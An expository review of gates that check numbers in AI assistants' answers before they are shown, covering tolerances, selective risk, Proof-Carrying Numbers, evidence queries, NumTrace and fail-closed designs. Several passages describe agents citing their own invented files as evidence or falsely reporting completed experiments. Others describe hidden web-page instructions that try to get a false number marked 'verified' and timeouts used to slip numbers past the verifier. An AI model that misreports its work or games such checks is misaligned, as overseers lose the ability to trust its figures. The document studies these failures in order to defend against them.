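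Squared error ranks these mistakes in the wrong order. The rounded revenue is harmless for most purposes, while the fee is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Yet the rounding has a squared error about 16 million times as large, because the revenue is much larger than the fee. Relative error ranks the two correctly, but it penalizes overstatement more than understatement. Reporting \$4.32 billion as \$4.32 million is a relative error of 99.9%, and reporting it as \$4.32 trillion is one of 99,900%, though both are off by a factor of a thousand. Comparing logarithms would treat the two alike, but it fails for zero and negative figures.

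A figure's distance from the correct value does not show whether it comes from the wrong period. If revenue had not changed between 2024 and 2025, the figure for the wrong year would have an error of zero. The harm a mistake does also depends on whether the reader notices it. Most analysts would question a revenue of \$4.32 trillion, but \$4.00 billion looks plausible.

The conditional mean is also no longer a sensible answer. Suppose a table gives revenue as 4,320, and its damaged heading leaves a 99% chance that the unit is millions of dollars and a 1% chance that it is billions. The mean, which minimises the expected squared error, is 0.99 × \$4.32 billion + 0.01 × \$4,320 billion, or about \$47.5 billion. This is certain to be wrong because it matches neither possible value.

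Chow's rule still works because it allows any loss. The designer can assign a loss of 1 to any figure that is wrong in a way that matters and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then the most probable one, \$4.32 billion, with a conditional risk of 1%. The designer could also assign a larger loss to a wrong sign than to a wrong definition. Either way, someone has to decide which differences matter.

### Tolerance

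A tolerance is how far a figure may be from the true value and still count as correct. Changing it changes the measured selective risk, even though the system's answers stay the same.

Suppose two systems each release 100 figures. System A rounds 20 of them by up to 0.5% and gets the unit wrong in one. System B copies every figure exactly but takes six from the previous year, each about 7% off.

| Tolerance | Selective risk, system A | Selective risk, system B |
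|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 6% |
| 8% | 1% | 0% |

Each change in tolerance reverses which system looks better. The 8% tolerance also accepts all of system B's mistakes as correct, because it is wide enough to cover a year's change in the figure. A checker therefore has to test the period, unit and definition separately, and apply the tolerance only to figures that pass.

The form of the tolerance matters as well. A relative tolerance becomes too strict near zero. With a 1% tolerance, a true growth rate of 0.1% allows an error of only 0.001 percentage points. A fixed tolerance of \$1 million is strict for the company's revenue but would accept \$5 for the meeting fee. Another option is to judge a figure by the digits it shows. "\$4.3 billion" is then correct if the true value lies between \$4.25 billion and \$4.35 billion, which is how many readers would understand it.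 But this rule rewards vagueness, because "\$4 billion" would also pass.

The binomial bound on selective risk works with any of these definitions, provided that the designer fixes the tolerance before seeing the labelled answers. Loosening the tolerance until the system meets its target has the same effect as trying many thresholds and keeping the one that happened to perform best.

### Intervals, rounded values and bounds

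A classifier that is unsure between two categories usually has to pick one or abstain, but a system that reports numbers can also make a weaker statement that is more likely to be true.

An interval is better than withholding when every value in it would lead the user to the same decision. If a lender requires growth of at least 5%, "between 7% and 9%" is enough to decide, but "between 3% and 9%" is not. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee that intervals contain the truth is of limited use if they are too wide to inform a decision, in which case the system still needs a way to abstain.

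Withholding answers whenever the interval is wide removes many intervals that contain the true value, because wide intervals miss less often. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) tested this rule on 18 datasets with networks that give a value, an interval or no answer. Width was a fairly good guide to large errors in the single value, with the larger error having the wider interval in about 72% of comparisons. But an interval that missed the true value was wider than one that contained it in only 38% of comparisons.

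Width therefore has to be weighed against misses. Rubi and Katz use the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the truth. Lower scores are better. For intervals meant to contain the truth in a share $1-\alpha$ of cases, the penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the truth to the nearest end of the interval, or 40 times the distance for 95% intervals. A 95% interval from 7% to 9% scores 2 if growth was 8% and 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22 if it was 9.5%. One from 6% to 10% scores 4 in both cases.

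They also trained a selector to predict which intervals would miss. At about 70% coverage, 5.4% of the intervals it released missed the true value, compared with 11.3% when the system withheld the widest ones (both medians). The selector also had a better average Winkler score on every dataset. However, its intervals come with no guarantee. Conformal methods can provide one for intervals on all cases, but the usual guarantee no longer holds once the system selects which intervals to release.

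Showing fewer digits works when only the last ones are in doubt. If the accounts give revenue as \$4.32 billion and a press release gives \$4.34 billion, the assistant can report "\$4.3 billion" without settling which is right. Rounding can fail when the two figures fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as \$4.34 billion and \$4.36 billion do. An explicit interval would be clearer in that case.

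When parts of a total are missing, a bound can be a suitable answer. If three of a company's four divisions have a combined revenue of \$3.1 billion, the company's revenue is at least \$3.1 billion, assuming that figure excludes sales between divisions. The same reasoning fails for profit, because the fourth division may have made a loss.

Withholding a number is usually better than widening its interval when the doubt concerns the unit, the period or the definition. A wider interval around net income does not help if the figure is operating income. If only two readings are possible, the assistant could give both and state the uncertainty, but a reader may well copy one without the caveat.

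Coverage is harder to measure when a system can give an interval or a bound instead of an exact figure. A system could answer every question about revenue by saying that it was between zero and \$1 trillion. The designer should therefore count exact figures, intervals and bounds separately, and report how wide the intervals are.

### Many numbers in one report

Suppose a report contains 20 figures, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one figure is wrong is

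$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18.2\%$$

To reduce the chance of a flawed report to 5%, the designer would need an error rate of about 0.26% per figure if errors were independent. But errors are often linked, since an assistant that opens the wrong year's accounts may get every figure wrong. At the original error rate, the chance of a flawed report can be anywhere from 1% to 20% depending on how the errors cluster, although the expected number of wrong figures is always 0.2 per report.

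Selective risk and coverage therefore need separate definitions for numbers and for reports. Suppose report $i$ should contain $n_i$ numbers, the system releases $r_i$ of them, and $w_i$ of the released numbers are wrong.

| | Per number | Per report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $\sum r_i / \sum n_i$ | Share of reports with at least one released figure |
| Selective risk | $\sum w_i / \sum r_i$ | Among those reports, the share with at least one wrong figure |

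The definitions per number match those of Stradiotti and colleagues, who divide the total loss over released months by the number of months released.

A system given 100 reports of 20 figures each might release 60 reports in full and withhold five figures from each of the other 40. It then releases 1,800 of the 2,000 figures. If 18 of those are wrong, coverage per number is 90% and selective risk per number is 1%. Coverage per report is 100%, because every report is released at least in part, although only 60% of the reports are complete. Selective risk per report is 18% if the mistakes are in 18 different reports, but 2% if they are all in two.

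Someone who looks up single figures needs to know the risk that each one is wrong, but an analyst who feeds the whole report into a valuation needs the risk that the report contains any error, because one wrong input may make the valuation wrong. Withholding figures tends to make a report look safer because fewer remain that could be wrong, so the designer should also publish the share of reports with no figures withheld.

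### Figures computed from other figures

The growth rate of 8.0% depends on the revenues for 2024 and 2025. If the verifier cannot confirm the 2024 figure, the assistant should withhold both that figure and the growth rate. To do this reliably, it has to record the inputs of every computed figure. When the gate withholds a figure, it also withholds everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This includes statements without numbers, such as "Europe was the fastest-growing region", which depends on the growth rate of every region.

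Whether to withhold a figure depends on how the assistant obtained it. If it calculated total revenue by adding up the revenue of 20 divisions, one unconfirmed division is enough reason to withhold the total. If it read the total directly from the accounts, the total can pass its own check even when a division is unconfirmed. Reading totals directly also preserves coverage. If each division's figure independently has a 95% chance of being released, all 20 are available only about 36% of the time. The sum of only the divisions that passed is a different quantity, and calling it total revenue would be a definition error.

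A result can be too inaccurate even when its inputs have been confirmed. Suppose the two revenues appear as \$4.3 billion and \$4.0 billion, both correct to the digits shown. The rounded figures give growth of 7.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.9% to 10.1%. The relative error can be even larger when the result is a small difference between large figures. If revenue is \$4.32 billion and costs are \$4.10 billion, a 1% error in revenue changes the profit by about 20%. The system should therefore compute from unrounded inputs and apply a tolerance to the result as well as to the inputs.

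Withholding a figure may also fail to hide it. Suppose a company has three divisions and total revenue of \$4.32 billion. The assistant releases the total and the revenue of two divisions, \$1.90 billion and \$1.30 billion, but withholds the third. Any reader can subtract and get \$1.12 billion. If the total came from the accounts and the released figures are right, the third division's figure is too, and the assistant could have used the subtraction to check its own candidate. But if the assistant computed the total by adding the unconfirmed figure, subtracting gives that same figure back, and the total appears to support it. Readers can also work out a withheld year's revenue from the growth rate and the other year's revenue.

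If the assistant withholds everything computed from an unconfirmed figure, readers can't use those results to work the figure out. This is not enough if the figure is confidential, because readers could still find it by subtracting the other divisions' figures from a total read from the accounts. The assistant would then have to withhold a second division's figure too, so that subtraction gives only the sum of the two.

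## How can a number be checked before it is shown?

A verifier can check a number in several ways, some much stricter than others. The table uses the earlier example of 8.0% revenue growth, from \$4.00 billion in fiscal 2024 to \$4.32 billion in 2025. Each check catches the mistake that the one above it misses.

| Check | What it confirms | A mistake that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 4.32 and 4.00 appear in the accounts | The assistant divided them wrongly and reported 9.0% |
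| Recomputation | Dividing 4.32 by 4.00 gives growth of 8.0% | Both figures are the revenue of a single division |
| Binding | Both are the whole company's revenue, in dollars, for the right years | The analyst wanted growth without acquisitions |
| Formula | The calculation answers the question | The accounts themselves are wrong |

If the company bought a business that added \$100 million of revenue in 2025, growth without acquisitions was 4.22/4.00 − 1 = 5.5%, and the 8.0% is correct only as growth including acquisitions.

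Stricter checks need more information. A value check needs only the text of the accounts, a binding check needs a record of what each figure describes, and a formula check needs an interpretation of the analyst's question. A value check also becomes weaker as the document gets longer. If a filing contains 300 of the 900 possible three-digit numbers, a three-digit number picked at random has a one in three chance of matching one.

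### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Proof-Carrying Numbers, the protocol that Solatorio proposed, makes the value check stricter by comparing each number with one particular record. A model can retrieve the right figure and still write a different one, so the protocol checks the number at the last step, when the interface displays the text:

1. A retriever fetches a set of claims from a database. Each claim is a record with an identifier, an indicator (such as GDP growth), an entity, a date, a value, a unit, and details such as the version of the dataset.
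2. The model writes its answer and wraps each number in a token that carries a claim's identifier. A number without a token is "bare".
3. The verifier looks up the claim and compares the two values under a matching policy.
4. The interface puts a mark and the source's details on a number that matches, and a warning on one that fails. A bare number appears with neither.

Let $\hat{v}$ be the number in the text, converted to the claim's unit, and $v^*$ the value in the claim. There are four ways to match them:

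- **Exact:** $\hat{v} = v^*$.
- **Rounded:** both values give the same result when rounded to $d$ decimal places.
- **Alias:** $\hat{v}$ multiplied by a permitted scale factor equals $v^*$, so "4.32 billion" matches 4,320,000,000.
- **Tolerance with a qualifier:** $|\hat{v} - v^*| \le \max(\delta, \rho|v^*|)$, and the token includes a word such as "about".

A policy can permit several of these rules, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and rounding to one decimal place for economic growth. For the tolerance rule, suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points and $\rho$ is 5%. If the claim's value is 5.7%, the permitted difference is 0.285 points. "About 5.5%" passes, but "5.5%" fails because it has no qualifier.

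Solatorio's example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, which was 5.7%.

| Number in the text | Value in the claim | Exact | One decimal place | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5.7 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6% | 5.7 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 6.4% | 5.7 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 5.69% | 5.69201612823412 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last row comes from his sample implementation, where the World Bank's database returned the figure with all 14 decimal places. Under the exact policy, the interface flagged the model's "5.69%" and would have flagged even "5.7%". Exact matching is therefore practical only when the database stores figures at the precision people quote.

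The third row shows a gap in the rounding rule. The rule rounds both numbers, and 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6, so a reader could see "6.4%" with a mark. A safer rule would round only the stored value and require the text to show exactly that result. The alias rule has a similar gap. It checks that some permitted factor makes the values equal, but not that the matching word appears in the text. If the token contains only "4.32" and the next word is "million" instead of "billion", the number can still pass.

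### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol, most of which follow directly from its design.

| Property | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every marked number matches a retrieved claim | The verifier applies the policy correctly |
| Completeness | Every number that matches its claim gets a mark | The model attaches the claim's identifier |
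| Fail-closed | A number with no valid claim, or one that fails its check, stays unverified | "Unverified" is the default |
| Monotonicity | A stricter policy never adds marks | The looser policy accepts everything that the stricter one accepts |
| Renderer robustness | Nothing the model writes can make a number count as verified | The interface works out the status itself |
| Tamper evidence (optional) | An altered claim has a negligible chance of earning a mark | Data providers sign their claims, and the cryptography is secure |

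The interface that displays a number needs to resist manipulation, because a web page might contain hidden instructions telling the model to write "verified" beside a false number. The interface ignores such text when it decides a number's status, but a tick that the model types could still fool a reader unless the interface removes it or uses a mark that text cannot imitate.

The assumption behind monotonicity is easy to break, because rounding to whole numbers is not always looser than rounding to one decimal place. Suppose the claimed value is 5.46 and the text has 5.5. Both round to 5.5 at one decimal place, but to 5 and 6 as whole numbers. A designer who wants a looser policy should therefore keep the existing rule and also accept matches under whole-number rounding.

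Soundness guarantees only that a marked number matches the claim it cites, so an error copied from the database still gets a mark. The verifier also ignores the words around the number. If the model writes that Malaysia's economy grew by 5.7% but attaches the identifier of the claim about the Philippines, the number gets a mark because the values match. A reader who opens the source details can see that the country is wrong. The claim contains most of the information needed to check that the number fits the sentence, but the protocol does not make that comparison.

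Because the protocol only labels numbers, a designer building a gate would have to find every number in the text, including those without tokens, and remove each one that has no mark. Coverage would then depend on how reliably the model writes tokens. Solatorio says early experiments gave "reasonable recall" but reports no figures. The gate would also withhold the 8.0% growth rate, even if both revenues matched their claims, because Solatorio leaves support for numbers computed from several claims to future work.

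### Running a second query

A commercial system that Singh and Sharma (2026) describe in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* does block release. It writes standing reports on a company's data, such as a summary of its sales tax, before anyone asks a question. Language-model agents build each report from views, which are panels of figures, charts and tables. For every figure in a view, the agent also writes an evidence query, a separate database query that should produce the same number. A program without a language model then decides what to publish:

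1. It runs each evidence query and compares the result $e$ with the figure $d$ in the view.
2. The figure passes if the two differ by at most 1%:

$$\frac{|d - e|}{\max(|d|, |e|, \epsilon)} \le 0.01$$

3. It confirms that every chart and table refers to a real column of the data.
4. If anything in a view fails, it suppresses the whole view. If no view is left, it hides the report.

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

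Hiding a whole view because one figure failed its check also withholds the figures that passed. A view with more figures is more likely to contain one that fails.

Singh and Sharma explain that they allow a 1% tolerance because a figure calculated in two ways can differ slightly from rounding. Rounding differences are usually far smaller than 1%, so the tolerance also lets some real errors through. If the view gives revenue of \$4.32 billion and the evidence query gives \$4.28 billion because it omits a small subsidiary, the difference is 0.93% and the figure passes.

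A more basic weakness of the check is that the same agent writes both calculations. If it counts cancelled orders as sales in both, they give the same wrong number. Singh and Sharma say that the check certifies the arithmetic but not the definition of the metric. Checking the formula would require approved definitions to compare it against. Some companies maintain these in a "metrics layer", but Singh and Sharma's system does without one to avoid writing definitions for each customer. Even with approved definitions, someone or something has to choose the one that fits the question.

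The evidence that the system works comes from a single customer, for whom it explored ten tables and produced seven reports. One report included a net sales-tax figure of about 9.8 million rupees that its query had reproduced. Nobody collected the correct values, so the error rate among the published figures is unknown.

### Keeping the model's own files out of the evidence

Checking a number against evidence fails if the model can write the evidence. For example, an agent might write an invented investment return into a file, then cite the file as its source. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a framework that prevents this for agents that research trading strategies. The framework accepts as evidence only results from approved tools and from the engine that tests strategies on past prices. It excludes every file the model has written or edited, even one whose contents match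 an engine file.

The model submits each draft with a hidden list that says which tool call, field or test run each number came from. The checker looks for the number only in the listed source, so the same value in another run does not count. For a computed figure, it also repeats the calculation and requires evidence for every input. If a number fails the check, the system can repair the reference, retrieve more evidence or ask for a revision. When its attempts run out, it removes unsupported figures where it can and checks what remains. If that fails, the user gets a fallback message instead of the answer.

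Wu and colleagues tested the checker on 24 claims about two strategies. Eight were correct, eight gave one strategy's figure for the other, and eight used a figure that belonged to neither. The checker accepted the eight correct claims and rejected the other 16. A simpler version, which pooled the figures from both runs without tracking which run each came from, accepted all eight claims that named the wrong strategy because their values were in the pool. A gate using this version would have released 16 claims, half of them wrong. That share follows from the test's equal mix of claims, so it doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. A third version, which admitted no files from the testing engine, rejected all eight correct claims.

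They also ran four complete trials with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two on pricing options and two on measuring the risk of a loss. The agent saved the correct numbers in all four, but the system released the full answer in only one. In two, it released the answer after removing figures it could not support, and in the last it declined to confirm the agent's correct results. Four trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a strict check can withhold correct answers.

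A unit error also got through in both pricing trials. The saved reports included theta, the rate at which an option loses value as time passes, and described a daily figure as an annual one. The call option was worth 10.45 and was losing about 6.41 a year, or 0.018 a day, so a reader who took 0.018 as the annual rate would think the option barely loses value. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checker does not cover every unit label or financial interpretation, or automatically cover report files that tools generate. They suggest attaching the unit and definition to each result in a form that a program can check.

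### Tying research claims to run records

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that run machine-learning experiments. Such an agent may report that it has trained a model when no model exists. EviBound blocks the claim unless it finds a matching record in MLflow, a program that logs experiments and their output files.

Before the experiment, an approval gate checks a contract that lists the evidence the agent must produce: a run identifier, output files, metrics with permitted ranges, and a status of "finished". The gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must all approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7. After the experiment, a verification gate queries MLflow to confirm that the run exists, that it finished, and that the files are there. If the contract requires particular metrics, the gate also confirms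 that their recorded values are within the permitted ranges.

This check can miss false numbers. In one of Chen's examples of a false claim, a report gives an accuracy of 94.3% when the metrics file contains 76.2%. If the contract allows any accuracy between 70% and 100%, the recorded 76.2% passes, and the verification gate never compares it with the 94.3% in the report. The agents' own code also writes the run record, so a faulty program can log a wrong metric that passes. Vibe-Trading avoids part of this problem by having a shared engine compute the metrics.

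Chen compared three systems on eight tasks, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Tasks with verified evidence | "Hallucination rate" in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 0 of 8 | 100% |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (the paper gives both) | 25% |
| Both gates | 7 of 8, with one blocked before it ran | 0% |

The system without gates did not have to log its work in MLflow, so a lack of records does not show that all eight claims were false. According to Chen, the 25% consists of two tasks that the verification gate failed and blocked. No false claim got through in either task, so the approval gate helped there by avoiding wasted runs. It also blocked a task because the contract contained placeholders, although the system with only a verification gate had completed and verified that task.

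Chen's way of measuring nearly guarantees the 0% result, because the test for a false claim largely repeats the queries that the gate has already made. Even with an independent test, seven tasks without a mistake would give a 95% upper bound of about 35% on the error rate. The eight tasks took 26 minutes with both gates, only two more than without any.

### Right number, wrong account

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) built *NumTrace*, a test with 540 questions about American company filings, to measure how often agents copy a number correctly but misstate what it describes. The questions cover financial statements, executives' deferred pay, and Form 13F, on which large investment managers report the shares they hold. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it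 is the holding of just one of the group's firms, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

NumTrace gives each number in an agent's report three verdicts:

- **Value:** the digits match the cited source, allowing for rounding. For a computed figure, the inputs must match their sources and the agent's formula must give the stated result.
- **Binding:** the number describes the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent says it does. "Scope" separates, for example, one firm's holding from its group's.
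- **Support:** the cited source is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding.

A number that passes on value and fails on binding is a "right number, wrong account" error. If $V_i$ and $B_i$ are 1 when claim $i$ passes each check and 0 when it fails, the rate of these errors among $N$ claims is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(1 - B_i)$$

Separate pass rates for value and binding cannot replace this measure. Suppose 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding. If the same ten claims fail both checks, a gate that tests only the value blocks every mistake. If ten claims fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, that gate releases 90 claims, ten of them wrong.

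Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, each of which retrieved passages, extracted figures, made calculations and wrote a short report.

| Model | Claims scored | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Right number, wrong account | The same, Form 13F only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 34.3% |

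These figures imply that a gate that checked only the value would have had a selective risk of 6.3% for Claude, 5.3% for GPT and 15.6% for DeepSeek, counting binding failures as mistakes. Without a gate, the share of claims failing on value or binding was 7.2%, 6.5% and 19.7%. The gate would therefore have removed only a small part of the errors, because these agents rarely miscopy a number. It would also have withheld many correct figures. A financial analyst reviewed 31 claims that had failed on value and judged that 26 should have passed.

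The errors pass a value check because the digits are in the source, but the rule for interpreting them is often elsewhere. On Form 13F, for example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023, and in dollars from then on, so the same digits can represent amounts that differ by a factor of a thousand depending on the filing date. To find a group's total holding, the agent has to combine rows from several firms' filings, and a column of references to other managers determines which rows count. On questions about group totals, about 91% of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. In half of the errors on these questions, the agent gave one firm's holding as the group's. The exact rates are uncertain because the results cover only nine groups.

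Many of the wrong figures are also plausible. When asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, GPT answered \$4.89 billion, leaving out \$63 million of bank loans. The correct figure was \$4.96 billion. A check with a loose tolerance could miss this 1.3% error.

Sometimes the number is right by coincidence. An agent gave the correct 50% limit on a kind of deferred pay at Apple but took it from the wrong year's filing, which had the same limit. In 37 of the "right number, wrong account" errors, the reported number equalled the correct answer. NumTrace counts these as errors because the evidence does not support the claim, though a user who needed only the number would not have been misled.

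Some errors count as binding failures because of where Zhu and colleagues drew the line between value and binding. Their value check ignores scale, so "\$0.54 million" passes on value when the filing says \$542, and fails on binding. They also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a binding failure, which makes their binding check partly a formula check. For example, DeepSeek correctly calculated the change in value of an investment bank's Alphabet shares, but the figure should have been for the bank's largest holding, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. "Right number, wrong account" errors make up 68% to 82% of the claims that fail any check. The range is 54% to 72% if computed results that miss the correct answer are excluded.

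The scoring program also makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues examined 224 failures from an early version and found that 172 were the program's errors. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers. After the fixes, the overall pass rate on binding was 90.6% according to the program and 88.0% according to the analyst's review. The scores are not suitable for ranking the agents, because each agent answered every question only once and the share of claims that the program could not score ranged from 4% for GPT to 37% for Claude.

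NumTrace cannot serve as a gate because it relies on reference answers that its designers prepared in advance. Zhu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a gate that would establish the binding from filing rules and XBRL, a system of tags companies use to label the concept, period and unit of figures in their financial statements. XBRL does not cover everything a binding check needs for holdings or deferred pay, so the gate's designer would have to write rules for those. NumTrace needed 216 rules for its reference answers, and for 194 of those rules Zhu and colleagues had to choose between reasonable readings that would give different values.

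## What should happen when a check fails or cannot be run?

A "failed" check can mean that the verifier found the number wrong or that it didn't reach a result. A cautious system withholds the number in both cases, but what it does next and what it tells the user should depend on which kind of failure occurred.

### Four outcomes

A check can end in four ways. In the table, the assistant has again proposed revenue growth of 8.0% for fiscal 2025.

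| Outcome | What happened | What the system should do | What the user should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Every required check ran and succeeded | Release the figure | The figure and its source |
| Reject | A check found a conflict | Withhold it, then correct the figure or the check | The figure conflicted with the accounts |
| Cannot tell | A required check did not finish | Withhold it, then find the evidence or repair the verifier | Which evidence is missing |
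| Nothing to check | No check applied | Find out why before doing anything else | Depends on the reason |

After a rejection, the system should tell the user "this figure conflicted with the accounts" rather than "this figure is wrong", because verifiers make mistakes too. In Guan and colleagues' test on 357 answers from agents, 65 of the 200 answers the verifier rejected were right, as were 33 of the 67 on which it abstained. Rejections were more reliable on a second set of questions, where the verifier could compare each answer with tagged facts in company filings, but 17 of the 111 rejected answers were still right. Some false rejections come from misreading the evidence. In a case from *VeriFin*, the verifier mistook the net value of a company's property for the gross value and wrongly adjusted it for depreciation.

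A verifier may find nothing to check for three reasons. First, the answer may contain no numbers because the question didn't call for any, as when a user asks who audits the company. A gate for numbers should let that answer through. Second, the answer may contain a number that none of the verifier's rules cover, such as an estimate of customer satisfaction. A fail-closed gate withholds that number because it is unverified. Third, the answer may lack a number that the user asked for, which makes it incomplete. A verifier that only looks for errors in the numbers it finds would treat the first and third cases alike, so it must also check whether the answer includes the numbers the question calls for.

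### Is missing evidence a reason to reject?

Researchers disagree about when a check should return "cannot tell" instead of a rejection. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who study checks on software agents' work, treat almost every result as a pass or a rejection. They allow a third verdict, "incapacity", only when someone has called the checker incorrectly or when a file that the agent is not permitted to write is missing or unreadable. They never count an empty or garbled submission as incapacity, because the absence of anything to examine is a finding about the agent's work.

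They adopted this rule because the verdict decides what happens next. After a rejection, the agent learns what was wrong and tries again. After a report of incapacity, the run stops, because the agent cannot repair the checker's own files. Before the rule, 24 of their checkers reported incapacity when an agent submitted something empty or malformed, so an agent that had made a small formatting mistake was shut down when it could have fixed it on the next attempt.

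The old verdicts also distorted the measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checkers by deliberately damaging good submissions and counting how many the checkers caught. The checkers returned "incapacity" on 84 of the 233 damaged submissions, and the count excluded these. The measured error rate looked perfect partly because many of the hard cases had been left out.

Guan and colleagues disagree with Bhardwaj and colleagues about answers that are present but lack support. Their verifier rejects only proven violations, so it abstains when evidence is missing or when none of its checks apply. The two groups agree about missing answers, and Guan and colleagues' verifier counts it as a violation when the agent leaves out a claim that the question requires.

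Suppose the assistant submits 8.0% without the accounts it was told to attach. Bhardwaj and colleagues' rule would reject the submission, and Guan and colleagues' rule would return "cannot tell". If the accounts are easy to find, rejection works better, because the assistant can fetch them and resubmit. But if the company has not published its accounts, rejection leaves the assistant searching for them until its attempts run out. The rejection rule depends on the agent being able to produce whatever it is responsible for, which is usually possible for a program or a report but may not be for evidence about the world.

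A system that abstains gives the same verdict whether the document is unpublished, the assistant failed to attach a published document, or the verifier could not read it, so readers can't tell from the verdict alone who should act.

A system can avoid this choice by recording both what the check established about each withheld number and who can do something about it. In the example, the first entry would be "not determined", and the second would be "the assistant" if the accounts exist and "nobody yet" if they don't. The system uses the first entry to decide what to tell the user and the second to decide whether to try again.

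### Passing on checks that never ran

A more dangerous mistake is to treat an unfinished check as a pass. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate meant to block faulty releases of a system that detects problems in sensor data. On one run, the gate reported a pass even though two checks that test whether the detector stays silent when it should had not run, and another group had run only six of its eight checks. A database had not been set up in the test environment, so every check that needed it stopped with an error.

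The gate passed because it counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result. When no check produced one, it found no violations and passed. A second rule tested whether the results were inconsistent, and treated "no answer" as "no". Each part of the gate worked as its programmer intended, and the builds kept passing for about two weeks.

Jeon made four changes:

- The gate reports how many checks ran next to how many should have run.
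- It works out the expected number from the definitions of the checks, so that adding a check raises the number automatically.
- It has a third value, "unable to determine", which blocks the release.
- The second rule now asks whether the results are known to be consistent, instead of whether they are known to be inconsistent.

The next build failed on the same six of eight checks that had been passing. Jeon recommends testing every gate with an input on which no check can run, because this fault never appears when all the checks produce results. Jeon's own tool for finding confidential terms in files had the same fault. It reported a pass after skipping the only file it received.

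Bhardwaj and colleagues found similar faults in a catalogue of their own agents' checks. One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in the format of the law reports it recognized. An invented case cited to any other law report therefore passed unchecked.

A check can also run in full and still test nothing, because the evidence comes from the system under test. The sensor system included two verifiers that checked whether a repair had worked. One relied on 24 values, all written by the system itself. The other should have examined 45 newly written rows, but it read eight other rows instead and reported success. Counting how many checks ran would not reveal this. The verifier also has to check where each value came from, which is why Wu and colleagues' checker excludes files that the model has written.

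Jeon's account covers one anonymous system that outsiders cannot inspect and two open-source projects with related faults. It shows how such failures happen but, as Jeon says, not how common they are.

### When the verifier goes down

The sensor system's gate was fail-open by accident, so it let a release through unless it had found a problem. A fail-closed gate lets a number through only if a check has finished and passed. The two behave the same when every check finishes, but differ when the verifier crashes, loses its connection or runs out of time.

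Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 figures a day, of which 80 are wrong. The verifier normally passes 95% of the right figures and 10% of the wrong ones. Then it goes down for a day.

| | Right figures shown | Wrong figures shown | Figures withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier working | 874 | 8 | 118 | 0.9% |
| Outage, fail-open | 920 | 80 | 0 | 8% |
| Outage, fail-closed | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | None released |

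With a fail-open gate, users see ten times as many wrong figures as usual, with no sign that anything has changed. The assistant may even seem to work better, because it answers every question. With a fail-closed gate, users lose 874 correct figures, but they notice at once and can look the figures up elsewhere. Somebody will also complain, so the outage is likely to be short.

Releasing unchecked figures is sometimes better than failing closed. Releasing everything has an expected loss of 0.08 per figure, so by Chow's rule it is better than withholding everything if the reject cost is above 0.08. An analyst who needs a rough picture within the hour might well prefer 1,000 figures with 80 mistakes to none. However, this comparison assumes that a mistake does as much harm during an outage as at any other time. Users who have learned to trust checked figures will probably read them less carefully,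 so a wrong figure released during an outage may do more harm.

Outages are also more likely on the figures that most need checking, because a verifier runs out of time mostly on long, complicated filings, where the assistant makes more mistakes. If it times out on 100 such figures a day and 30 of them are wrong, a fail-open gate releases all 30 errors. Anyone who can make the verifier time out, for example by padding a document, can also get a false number past the gate.

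Between the two extremes, the system can hold the figures and release them once the verifier is working again and has passed them, which suits a weekly report but not a live conversation. It can also show them with a visible warning, as the Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol does with numbers that fail its check. The right choice may depend on who sees the result. Jeon's repaired gate is strict on the server that approves releases but lenient on programmers' own computers, where a missing database is normal and nobody else relies on the outcome.

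### What a refusal should contain

A message that says only "I can't answer that" leaves the user guessing whether the question was improper, the company has no such figure, or the system is broken. A useful refusal names the number, the check that did not pass, and the missing evidence. For example:

> I can't give revenue growth for fiscal 2025 because I could not find the company's accounts for that year, which I need to confirm the figure. Revenue for fiscal 2024 was \$4.00 billion.

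The user now knows what to look for and still gets the figure that passed its check. If the accounts were available but the verifier could not work out which line to use, the message should include this, because the user may be able to identify the right one.

Some public bodies also give a reason when they withhold a statistic. The Office of Health Analytics' *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* for Oregon health data suggest wording such as "not available due to selection bias" when a survey's respondents do not represent the population. Readers can then tell that a larger sample of the same kind would not help.

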